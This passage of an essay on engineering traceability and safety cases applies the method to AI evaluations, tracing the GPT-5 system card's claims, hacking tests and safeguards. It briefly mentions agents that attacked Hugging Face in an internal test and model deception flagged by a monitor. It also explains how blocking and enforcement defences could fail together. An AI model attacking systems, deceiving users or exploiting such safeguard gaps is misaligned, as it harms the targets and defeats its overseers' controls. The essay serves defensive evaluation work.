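| Entries never exceed payments | Linked | Linked | |
| Anyone who has paid can get in | | Linked | |
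| Visitors can get out in a fire | | | |

The fire requirement has an empty row, so no test supports it. The welcome message test has an empty column, which makes it an orphan. Either it is unnecessary or the zoo has a requirement that nobody wrote down. NASA's software handbook makes a similar point, that recording links in both directions helps ensure developers design and test everything required and build nothing else.

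The links also help with change-impact analysis, which means working out what a planned change will affect. If the zoo starts selling season tickets, some visitors will enter without inserting a coin. The engineers can follow the links from the two payment requirements to Tests 1 and 2, and leave Test 3 unchanged. Anyone could do this in their head for a turnstile, but not for an aircraft with thousands of requirements.

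A filled cell in the matrix shows only that someone linked a test to a requirement. The turnstile could pass both tests of the first requirement while visitors climbed over the barrier. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the assumption that nobody can climb over belongs to K, which this matrix does not record.

### What regulators ask for and what they get

Some industries explicitly require traceability in documents such as DO-178C, the guideline for aircraft software, and ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles (Rempel, 2016, *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability*). Under DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, how far a requirement had to be traced depended on how critical it was, and the links could extend to the design, the source code and the executable program.

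*Software and Systems Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects* (Cleland-Huang, Rayadurgam and colleagues, 2015), a report on a seminar of researchers and engineers, gives two reasons why guidelines demand traceability links. Links can show directly that a developer dealt with a particular hazard, and they can be an indirect sign that the developer worked carefully. The indirect sign is weaker evidence, because a developer can add the links at the end. Practitioners told Cleland-Huang that developers often do this, mainly to satisfy the regulator.

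The traceability links that regulators receive can be poor. In *Strategic Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects*, Mader, Jones and colleagues (2013) examined 10 submissions that manufacturers had prepared for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices. They found nine widespread problems that made it harder for the regulator to assess the products' safety quickly. All the manufacturers had tried to follow the FDA's guidance, but almost every submission had serious deficiencies, such as missing links, redundant links, or links at an unhelpful level of detail. For example, a link from "the pump delivers the right dose" to a 300-page test report would be of little use to a reviewer. A later analysis of seven projects from the car, aviation, medical and space industries found similar problems.

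The FDA study describes what some manufacturers submitted. It was not an experiment, and it does not show whether the devices with the worst traceability links were more dangerous.

Cleland-Huang partly blames the rules, which tend to demand links between almost every pair of document types without giving a good reason for each. Developers who don't see the point supply only some of the links, and regulators tend to accept this, so developers learn that they can leave links out. Cleland-Huang suggests it might be better to focus on links between hazards, safety claims and the evidence for those claims.

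### Experimental and correlational evidence

The strongest evidence for traceability comes from a controlled experiment by Patrick Mäder and Alexander Egyed, reported in *The Benefits of Traceability During Software Implementation* (2015). In the experiment, 71 participants repeated real changes to two existing programs, with trace links for half the tasks and without them for the other half. With links, they worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions.

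Because this was an experiment, it is good evidence that the links caused the improvement. But participants sketched their solutions on paper instead of writing working code. This kept the focus on understanding the problem but left out the debugging and testing that take up much of a programmer's time.

The experiment also measured the benefit of having links without subtracting the time spent creating them. Suppose a change takes an hour without links, and links reduce this by 24%, or about 14 minutes. If the links took 100 hours to create and maintain, the team would need to make over 400 such changes to recover that time. Avoiding a single serious mistake could be worth more than those 100 hours, so the case for links is probably stronger for a heart monitor than for a game.

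Participants used the links to work out how to change a program. Someone reviewing a safety claim instead has to judge whether the evidence is good enough. Links could help the reviewer find the evidence faster without making that judgement any easier, so we shouldn't expect the same 50% improvement.

Patrick Rempel and Mäder then studied medium to large open-source projects. For each component, they measured how well the existing links supported a particular development activity and compared this with the number of defects. They found a statistically significant relationship, which Mäder interprets as evidence that traceability improves quality. Mäder's summary doesn't give the size of the effect.

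This second study is correlational, although Mäder writes that traceability "significantly affects" the defect rate. Careful programmers may both record more links and make fewer mistakes. Developers may also skip the links when working in a hurry on a component that already has many defects. The experiment makes a causal explanation more plausible, but it doesn't show how much of the difference in these projects the links caused.

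### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, about 39 seconds after its main engine ignited. The official inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), shows how an unstated assumption can survive extensive testing and documentation.

Ariane 5 measured its movements with an inertial reference system almost the same as the one on Ariane 4. The software converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a format with an upper limit. Ariane 4 could not reach this limit during the first 40 seconds of flight, when the calculation was running. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast and exceeded the limit.

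The software responded to the error by shutting down the computer, which makes sense if the cause is a random hardware fault and a working backup can take over. But the backup ran the same software and had failed for the same reason about 0.05 seconds earlier. The rocket's main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed system as flight data. It swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket broke apart.

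Engineers had noticed that seven variables could cause this kind of error. They protected four and left three unprotected, including the one for horizontal velocity, because the computer had a workload limit. They reasoned that the three either had physical limits or had a large safety margin. Project partners at several contractual levels agreed to this decision, but the board found no direct reference in the source code to the justification for it. The board concluded that the volume of documents had "essentially obscured" the assumption from outside reviewers, though no one had intended this.

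The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the reference system's specification. Because none of the requirements mentioned the new trajectory, an ordinary traceability matrix could have had a passing test for every one of them. The foreword to the board's report even praises the "completeness and traceability" of the project's documents.

Tracing the requirement back to its origin might have helped. The calculation that failed was useful only before launch. Engineers had kept it running into the flight so that earlier Ariane rockets could restart a countdown quickly after a late delay, and they had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature. But even engineers who knew this might have left the calculation in. The board presumes that the project kept it because changing software that had worked well on Ariane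 4 seemed unwise.

More realistic testing could also have caught the fault, even if nobody had written the assumption down. The project's full flight simulations used a simplified substitute for the reference system, and the board found that including the real system could have revealed the problem. The board recommended including trajectory data in specifications and tests, and giving documents that justify design decisions the same attention as code. It also asked that reviewers consider "the substance of arguments", not merely check that someone had done the verification.

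### Giving assumptions a place

Engineers use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) to draw safety arguments as diagrams. Each claim, or "goal", sits in a rectangle and connects to the smaller claims that support it, which eventually connect to evidence. Each assumption sits in an oval marked "A", connected to the claim that relies on it. A diagram for Ariane 5 could have connected the claim "the reference system works throughout the launch" to the assumption "horizontal velocity stays below the software's limit for the first 40 seconds". Anyone who knew the new trajectory could then have challenged that assumption.

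In GSN, an assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported. Marking a statement as an assumption therefore doesn't provide evidence that it is true, and authors can mark only the assumptions they have noticed.

Assumption-based planning, which the American research organisation RAND developed for the US Army, is a way of deciding which assumptions need attention. Planners list the assumptions behind a plan and pick out those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. A vulnerable assumption is one that could plausibly become false during the plan's lifetime. The planners then prepare three things for each of these assumptions:

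- **A signpost**, which is a warning sign that the assumption may be failing. For the Ariane software, this could have been any proposal to use it on a rocket with a different trajectory.
- **A shaping action**, which makes the assumption more likely to stay true. The engineers could have written the velocity limit into the specification so that nobody would plan a flight that exceeded it.
- **A hedging action**, which reduces the damage if the assumption fails anyway. The computer could have kept sending its best estimate instead of shutting down, as the board later recommended.

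This list is easy to fill in after an accident. Before one, the method depends on people correctly judging which assumptions are vulnerable, and Ariane's engineers thought theirs were safe. A signpost could still have helped, because the engineers would have had to reconsider that judgement when the rocket changed, even if they had been confident in it for Ariane 4.

### Links that go out of date

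Rempel describes traceability as gradually decaying as software changes. If each new release makes 5% of the remaining correct links wrong and nobody repairs them, about 60% of the original links are still correct after ten releases. If getting from a requirement to its test takes three links, and errors in them are independent, about 21% of the complete paths are still correct.

Current tools mark a link as "suspect" when someone edits the item at either end, and a person then has to check whether the link still makes sense. Cleland-Huang and colleagues report that creating and maintaining links takes significant manual effort. A small wording change could cause many links to be marked as suspect, and a busy engineer might clear the warnings without reading them.

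Automation can do some of this work. At the same seminar, Markus Borg described ImpRec, a tool that suggests which documents and other items a change might affect. Borg and others tested it on 12 years of issue reports from an automation company. Its top ten suggestions included about 40% of the items that the changes actually affected. Starting from these suggestions could save an engineer time, but checking only them would miss more than half of the affected items.

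Out-of-date links can be worse than none if people trust them, and Rempel warns that developers base important decisions on links of doubtful quality. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2023) write in *Leveraging Traceability to Integrate Safety Analysis Artifacts into the Software Development Process* that safety cases are also hard to keep up to date, because safety analysis is often disconnected from development work. The cost of assessing and certifying a product can also discourage improvements by making the product difficult to change afterwards, which Rempel describes as a "Big Freeze".

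### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel touched a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The original manufacturers had already produced a safety case for the aircraft under contract. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes the official inquiry's finding that the safety case had taken nearly four years and cost over £400,000.

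In a speech to engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Charles Haddon-Cave summarised the lessons of *The Nimrod Review* (2009), which he wrote after leading the inquiry. He explained that the safety case left 40% of the risks open or without proper mitigation, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. It did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in the relevant part of the aircraft, despite the obvious danger of having fuel near very hot pipes. Officials signed off the safety case during a PowerPoint session. The people who flew and maintained Nimrods at their base had no part in writing it, and very few of them knew it existed.

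The review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes an assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway". People who believe this have little reason to worry about an unfinished safety case. An open hazard, like an empty row in a traceability matrix, shows where work is missing. Recording the gap did not help here because nobody had to close it before accepting the safety case.

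Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. They were too long, and they gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors tended to check whether people had followed the process rather than whether the argument was sound. A witness at the earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had also complained that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" without checking what was happening on the ground.

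GSN does not necessarily solve this problem. Haddon-Cave warns that when engineers start a diagram with the claim that a system is safe, they may simply look for ways to support it. Some of the diagrams he had seen were yards long, and readers can mistake that much detail for a strong argument. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety specialists at the University of York, suggested arguing that "the risks are controlled" rather than that the system is safe, and saying where more work is needed.

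One crash can't show how often safety cases fail, and inquiries don't cover the accidents that good safety cases prevent. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. The review recommended that the Ministry of Defence keep them but make them much shorter, rename them "risk cases", and give the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major role in writing them.

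## Tracing applied to AI evaluations

Engineers usually start with a system's requirements and look for the tests that support them. An outsider tracing an AI model often has to work backward from the test results, because a system card reports many results but rarely states the requirements behind them. *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models* (Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues, 2026) applies this backward tracing to OpenAI's 60-page *GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

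### From 74 claims to 22 requirements

Two researchers, one with expertise in AI safety and one in machine learning, first listed every claim in the card. They counted a statement as a claim if it was about what the model could or couldn't do, or about a threat that OpenAI had reduced. They then worked out which requirement each claim seemed to support. A third researcher, an expert in requirements and safety-critical systems, helped them settle disagreements, merge similar requirements and clarify ambiguous words. For example, they had to decide whether a biased answer counts as deception. OpenAI defines deception as misrepresenting the model's reasoning or actions, so they did not link the bias test to the requirement about deception.

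The analysis produced 74 claims, spread very unevenly across 22 requirements. Twenty-nine of the claims supported a single requirement about chemical and biological capabilities, and 23 of those supported no other requirement. The requirement "GPT-5 shall be fair" had one supporting claim, based on a social bias benchmark called BBQ. OpenAI reported the results without explaining what it meant by fairness or which groups it had in mind.

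An uneven spread isn't necessarily a fault, since a developer should probably collect more evidence about weapons than about most other things. The number of claims is also a poor guide to their strength, since ten more benchmarks like BBQ would still leave "fair" undefined.

Some requirements had no evidence that could show whether GPT-5 met them. One was that OpenAI would continue to research signs of emotional dependency and distress in users, which is a plan for future work, not a model behavior. Other requirements depended heavily on the same evidence. Eight shared a group of seven claims, and Khuu and colleagues estimate that a change to one claim could affect up to ten requirements. An auditor with limited time could start with the shared claims.

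Nine of the 22 requirements compare GPT-5 with earlier models. One requires GPT-5 to deceive users less often. OpenAI's monitor flagged deception in about 2.1% of responses from GPT-5's reasoning model, compared with 4.8% for o3, so GPT-5 meets this requirement. But we can't judge from this comparison whether 2.1% is acceptable.

Khuu and colleagues also drew diagrams for two of the requirements. Each diagram has a conclusion at the top, the strategies that support it below, and the evidence for each strategy at the bottom. When they separated chemical from biological capabilities, the chemical side had much less support. It had one assessment against a threshold, plus the general argument that OpenAI's safeguards work. The biological side had the same argument about safeguards, plus three other strategies for assessing how much the model could help people. Half of the evidence in the diagram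 was about safeguards.

### When the inferred requirement is wrong

The chemical and biological requirement begins "GPT-5 shall exhibit little to no chemical or biological (CB) capabilities", but OpenAI did not claim this. OpenAI decided to treat GPT-5's reasoning model as High capability in this area. It had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it thought the model was close to being able to and added safeguards as a precaution. Four months before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI wrote in the change log of its Preparedness Framework that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability".

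A more accurate requirement would be that people can't get serious help with biological or chemical weapons from GPT-5 as released. On a virology test, every model in OpenAI's comparison scored above the median expert's 22.1%. These scores look like a failure under the requirement that Khuu and colleagues inferred. GPT-5 could still meet the corrected requirement, but that would depend heavily on its safeguards, so the most important question is whether they work.

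Another inferred requirement is that GPT-5 "shall maximize its self-improvement capabilities within a defined scope". However, OpenAI tracks self-improvement as a danger, and it reported that GPT-5 stayed below its High threshold. GPT-5's reasoning model scored 2% on a set of 20 research and engineering problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. That would be a poor result if OpenAI wanted to maximise this ability, as this misreading implies, but it is reassuring if the aim is to stay below a threshold.

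The inferred requirement for hacking is also doubtful. It would require GPT-5 to refuse any practical help with cyberattacks, whereas OpenAI's main claim was that the model lacked High capability. So three careful researchers seem to have misread OpenAI's position to some degree in all three areas its framework tracks. Their counts of claims are still useful, but a reader who judged GPT-5 by these requirements could reach the wrong conclusion.

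Khuu and colleagues suggest interviewing the people who write system cards to see whether they agree with the inferred requirements. A developer could avoid most of the problem by publishing its requirements before it runs the tests.

OpenAI's own documents also partly explain why the chemical evidence is thin. OpenAI prioritises biological tests because biological threats are potentially more severe, and uses the results as indicators for the whole category. Greater severity is a good reason to test biology first, but it doesn't show that a model's biological ability indicates its chemical ability, so that assumption still needs a justification.

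The safeguards raise a similar question. The GPT-5 card describes a monitoring system whose first stage checks whether content is related to biology. If it is, a second model decides whether the content is safe to show the user. A reader tracing the chemical claim to this evidence would want to ask OpenAI what happens to a question about nerve agents. The company may have a good answer, such as separate training to refuse, but the question is easy to miss when "biological and chemical" is a single heading.

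### Tracing a lane-keeping system

Tracing is easier when engineers begin with the requirement. Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, do this for a system that keeps a car in the middle of its lane. A machine-learning model finds the lane markings in camera images, other software uses them to estimate the car's position, and a controller steers. They work down from the whole car to the model:

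1. The car must stay within the safe part of the road, with a failure probability below 1 in 100 million per hour.
2. The estimate of the car's sideways position must not be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 video frames in a row.
3. The model must classify lane markings with at least 88.9% accuracy. It must also find more than 91.0% of real markings, and more than 99.5% of the markings it reports must be real.

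Some of these numbers are easy to check. The car is 1.8 metres wide and the lane is 3.7 metres wide, so a centred car has 0.95 metres of space on each side, and an error of 0.66 metres would still leave it in the lane. A table connects every requirement to the one above it and points to the paragraph that justifies the link.

One of these links has a weak step. Shahbeigi and colleagues calculate that the model's error rate must stay below 2.7%, which means an accuracy of at least 97.3%, because an error in one frame may carry over to the next. They then relax the requirement to 88.9%, which allows about four times as many errors. They say they balanced the stricter figure against test results and the car's other protections. This may be reasonable, since the tracking software can fill in short gaps, but they don't show how they got from 97.3% to 88.9%. They also still use the 2.7% limit to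 calculate the other two figures in step 3.

Another requirement limits the model's mean squared position error to 0.66 metres. A squared distance should be in square metres, and a mean squared error of 0.66 square metres corresponds to a typical error of about 0.81 metres, which exceeds the original limit. Tracing didn't prevent either problem, but it made it possible to find both in a few minutes.

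The lane-keeping system also has a bounded operating setting, which a general-purpose model lacks. The example covers a US highway at a constant 31 metres per second (about 70 miles per hour), with no overtaking. Engineers call the full description of such a setting an operational design domain. Shahbeigi and colleagues organise it as a tree of attributes such as scenery, weather and moving objects. They start with one small part, such as driving in sunshine, then add others, such as rain, until the parts cover everything relevant to the model. They also record anything they decide doesn't matter.

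Nobody could draw a complete tree like this for a chatbot that people use for tax returns, poetry and malware. Its users can also connect it to tools that didn't exist when the developer tested it. And attackers search for a chatbot's weaknesses deliberately, whereas rain that confuses a camera does so by chance.

A developer can still set boundaries for part of the problem. Suppose an AI agent works only on one company's computers, with a fixed set of tools and known users. The developer could record these conditions and treat any new tool as outside the tested setting until someone has checked it. This would make a claim about the agent easier to support, though it wouldn't support any claim about the same model in a public chatbot.

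### Safety cases for AI models

Khuu and colleagues' diagrams are a light version of a safety case. In 2024, several researchers proposed fuller safety cases for the most capable AI models. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer and colleagues distinguished four kinds of argument a developer could make: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, control measures would prevent it from causing one, it can be trusted not to cause one, or credible AI advisers judge it safe.

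Goemans and colleagues worked out an argument of the first kind for hacking in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). They start with the claim that a model lacks the capabilities to pose unacceptable cyber risks, then break that claim into narrower ones. The developer identifies the ways the model could cause harm, derives proxy tasks from them, specifies the test settings, and connects the results to the claims. These steps cover nearly all the links between a score and a risk claim, but in a safety case the developer has to argue for each one.

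The template clarifies what a developer has to show, but showing it is just as hard. For the 40 hacking tasks, the developer would still have to justify its list of attacks and its choice of tasks. If it can't, the safety case will have the same gaps as the original argument, though readers should find them faster.

An argument that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability also fails once the model gains that ability. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. That August, GPT-5 was still below OpenAI's High threshold for hacking. By September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra had become the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold. A safety case for releasing Astra therefore has to rely on safeguards.

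For biological weapons, the GPT-5 card contains the outline of such an argument. OpenAI makes three claims:

- **Robustness:** users can't cause severe harm through the routes in OpenAI's threat model.
- **Enforcement:** if the model does give harmful help, OpenAI will detect it and respond before severe harm occurs.
- **Access control:** extra security reduces the chance that someone steals a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests.

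These claims need different evidence. Attempts to get around the safeguards can test robustness. To test enforcement, OpenAI would also need to know how long it takes to notice and ban a user, and whether the user could do serious damage in that time.

The first two claims are less independent than they look. OpenAI describes enforcement as a second line of defence, but it used the same classification of dangerous content to build its blocking system and to find accounts for human review. If an attacker finds a kind of question that this classification treats as harmless, both defences could fail together. Suppose blocking misses 5% of attacks. If enforcement fails independently and misses 10% of attacks, 0.5% escape both defences, but if it misses every attack that blocking misses, 5% do.

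### The 40 hacking tasks traced

The GPT-5 card also includes a table of assumptions from METR, which evaluated the model's ability to act autonomously. One assumption is that the model had no training that would encourage it to hide relevant information. The table lists this beside OpenAI's assertion that there was no direct training pressure to hide misaligned reasoning. METR said that this kind of background information made it much more confident in its conclusions than it had been in previous pre-release evaluations. The table connects an assumption to someone in a position to know whether it is true, which most system cards don't do.

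The hypothetical developer in the hacking example can do the same for its whole argument. It claims that releasing the model will not noticeably increase successful break-ins at small organisations. Each row of the table below covers one link between that claim and the decision to release.

| Link | Assumption | Evidence so far | Owner | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim to threat model: criminals who exploit software flaws | The model can't raise break-ins in any other way | None | Head of threat research | A break-in that began with an email the model wrote |
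| Threat model to proxy task: 40 practice systems | Small organisations' computers are at least as hard to break into | An expert compared the tasks with five real networks | Test designer | The model breaks into a copy of a typical dental practice's network |
| Proxy task to metric: share solved at the first attempt | A criminal gets one attempt at each target | None | Head of evaluations | Records of criminals trying the same target repeatedly |
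| Metric to threshold: 50% | A model below 50% gives criminals no noticeable help | Two employees' judgement | Risk manager | People with the model break into more test systems than people with their usual tools |
| Threshold to decision: release | Users can't get much more out of the model than the developer did | One week of trying different prompts and tools | Product manager | An outsider gets a much higher score on the same tasks |

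The owner is the person who has to answer questions about the assumption and watch for the observation in the last column. Without an owner, everyone might assume that someone else is checking.

In the third row, the metric doesn't match the threat model. The full threat model, as the head of threat research writes it out, describes criminals who use software to attack thousands of small organisations and can easily try again, but the metric counts only the first attempt. The threat researcher and the head of evaluations may each have made a sensible choice, since testing one attempt per task costs little and makes models easy to compare, and the problem appears only when someone reads the two choices side by side.

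The developer therefore runs the test again with ten attempts at each task. The model solves 22 of the 40 tasks at least once, or 55%. This is above the 50% threshold, but the developer chose that threshold for first attempts. Changing the metric has therefore put the next link in doubt too, and the risk manager has to decide what ten-attempt score would be worrying, which would have been better done before the new test.

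OpenAI's hacking tests already allow for repeated attempts, since their main metric is the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. But the number of trials matters as well. In an earlier test, ChatGPT agent failed one scenario in all 16 attempts. When OpenAI retested the model for the GPT-5 system card, it succeeded once in 30 attempts. If its true success rate was 1 in 30, it had a 58% chance of failing all 16 original attempts, so those failures were weak evidence that it couldn't do the task.

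The 12-attempt score is usually calculated as the chance that 12 attempts picked at random from the 30 include a successful one, so a single success raises a scenario's score from 0% to 40%. GPT-5's main reasoning model solved none of the five scenarios without hints. For any one scenario, no successes in 30 attempts is consistent with a true 12-attempt success rate of up to about 70%, at the 95% confidence level. So even if the metric matches the threat model, a score of 0% is too uncertain to show that the model would rarely succeed.

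Sometimes a link is missing, and a threshold would have no metric beside it in a trace table. For example, OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement includes producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". The forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement precisely, explain how to compare one release with another, or specify the number of months.

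If "several months" means six, OpenAI could make two and a half years of progress at the 2024 pace before this part of the threshold was met. The post suggests stopping when METR's 50% time horizon reaches two months, as evaluated by an independent body. This would supply a metric, but it would need its own row in the table because it assumes that the time horizon is a good measure of a model's ability to improve AI, and that evaluators can build and calibrate enough tasks of that length.

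### What the law requires

Two sets of rules now cover parts of this chain. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) applies to the largest developers. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| Part of the chain | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The developer explains how it deals with catastrophic risks as the law defines them | The developer analyses hacking, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and looks for other serious risks |
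| Threshold | The developer describes its thresholds and how it assesses models against them | The developer defines measurable levels of risk |
| Tests | The developer publishes summaries of its risk assessments and their results | The tests need internal and external validity, and elicitation that matches what attackers could realistically do |
| Assumptions | No specific duty to list them | The developer explains when its justification would no longer hold |
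| Changes | The developer publishes a revised framework, with reasons, within 30 days of a material change | The developer updates its report if it has reason to think the justification no longer holds |

The Code comes closer to requiring a trace. Its rule about when a justification would stop holding resembles the last column of the hacking table. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet both sets of rules, commits the company to recording "reasonably foreseeable conditions" of this kind for each decision to accept a risk. A company could satisfy the wording of such a rule with a vague condition, such as "new evidence of danger emerges". A condition like "an outsider solves more than half of the tasks" would be much more useful, because people could tell when it had been met.

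Neither SB 53 nor the Code requires a table that links each claim to a test. Under SB 53, a developer could publish its thresholds in one document and a summary of its results in another, and leave readers to work out how the results relate to the thresholds. Under the Code, companies send their reports mainly to the EU's AI Office, so the public may see only a summary.

OpenAI's framework also shows how a document's scope can limit a trace. It covers released models, but it covers internal use only in some cases, for risks from models getting around oversight. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test. A reader would have to ask whether a test environment counts as internal use and which part of the framework covers it.

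### Threats that nobody has listed

A trace table can't have a row for a threat that nobody has thought of. This is the method's most serious limit, because a full table could make an incomplete list of threats look complete.

A developer can at least give the list of routes to harm its own row, with the assumption that the list is complete. Any case of harm by an unlisted route could count as the observation that breaks this assumption. The owner then has to add the route and explain why the team missed it. This doesn't prevent the first such case, but it makes that case harder to treat as an exception.

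The lane-keeping study suggests another approach, listing settings instead of threats. Nobody can list every way to misuse a model, but a company should be able to list every place where people can use it. A table could have a row for each place and a column for each safeguard. Anthropic's human feedback platforms would then have had their own row, and someone would have had to fill in the cell for the biological classifiers. The company would need to build the list from its access records, since people working from memory could easily forget the same platforms again.

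This works for missing coverage, but threats can go unnoticed in other ways. It would not have helped with a new kind of attack on the public chatbot, for example, because any list would already include the chatbot.

### Complete tables with weak evidence

The Nimrod's safety case showed how paperwork can replace judgement, and the fairness diagram in the GPT-5 study shows how this could happen with AI. The diagram has a conclusion ("GPT-5 is fair"), a strategy (testing the model for bias) and evidence (the BBQ results). In this notation, the conclusion would fail if it had no evidence, so the BBQ results are enough to make the diagram complete.

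The diagram would look the same whether the results were good or bad, so someone has to read the results and decide whether they support the conclusion. GPT-5's reasoning model did slightly worse than o3 on the questions where the text supplies the answer. Khuu and colleagues also cite research on a Korean version of BBQ, which found that the original misses social biases specific to Korean culture.

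The column for what would break an assumption offers some protection, because it is harder to fill in without thinking. It also lets a reviewer choose the few assumptions that matter most and try to produce the observations that would break them, instead of checking that every cell has text in it. For the developer in the hacking example, this could be as simple as letting the model try ten times.

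Concentrating on a few assumptions would also keep the work manageable. Khuu and colleagues spent about ten hours in meetings agreeing on the claims in a 60-page card. At the same rate, Anthropic's 319-page card from June 2026 would contain almost 400 claims and take over 50 hours, not counting the time needed to judge the evidence. A developer could reasonably trace the claims about catastrophic harm in full and skip most of the others.

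### Details that could help an attacker

A published list of assumptions can reveal weaknesses. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish their assumptions, except where this would alert malicious actors to new threats. OpenAI's published account of its biological safeguards likewise summarizes an internal report that contains details attackers could use.

The danger of publishing varies a lot from row to row. Criminals learn nothing useful from reading that a developer's test allowed one attempt. But if Anthropic had published "the classifiers don't run on our human feedback platforms" while this was still true, it would have directed attackers to those platforms. In such a case, the developer should close the gap before publishing.

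A developer could keep two versions of the table when some weaknesses can't be fixed quickly. A regulator or independent reviewer would see the full version. The public version would still show that each weakness's row exists, who owns it, when someone last checked it and whether the reviewer accepted the evidence. SB 53 similarly lets a developer remove details from the documents it covers to protect public safety or trade secrets, but the developer has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

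The public would then have to trust the reviewer on the hidden rows. That is a drawback, though readers would still know how many rows were hidden and which claims depended on them.

### Models that change faster than documents

OpenAI's documents have lagged behind its models. GPT-5 was below the High threshold for hacking in August 2025, and about 13 months later Astra met the Critical threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026. The company does sometimes update older documents. In April 2026, eight months after GPT-5's release, it added a section to the model's system card about how well a monitor can detect safety problems by reading the model's written reasoning.

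Developers also save time by reusing evidence from similar models, but each reuse adds an assumption that could be wrong. OpenAI did not repeat its general safety tests on a version of GPT-5 that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, because it judged the standard version's results to be "strong proxies". That may well be right, but similar models can differ unexpectedly. By testing both the full-size and smaller versions of GPT-5's reasoning model in the hacking scenarios, OpenAI found that the smaller one did better. It solved one scenario twice without hints, while the larger model solved none.

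Software could do some of the updating. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes attaching a short machine-readable statement to each model, dataset or tool. The statement gives the safety property, a description, the metric, the value, the evidence and the conditions under which it holds. It also contains a digital fingerprint of the exact file the evaluators tested. If someone changes the model, the fingerprint no longer matches, and the release software can block the new version until it has its own evidence.

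Zhao also gives rules for combining these statements when developers put several components together. In one example, two models have robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6, and a "conservative" rule gives the combined system the lower score. That score can still be too high. If the system works only when both models are right, and they fail on different inputs, it will work on 40% of inputs. An automated rule like this would repeat the mistake for every new release until somebody checked the assumption behind it.

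The fingerprint also detects changes only in the developer's files. All five observations that would break the hacking developer's argument could happen without any change to the model. For example, criminals might start trying each target repeatedly, or an outsider might find better prompts. The software would still show every link as valid, so the owners need to recheck their assumptions on a fixed date even if the model hasn't changed.
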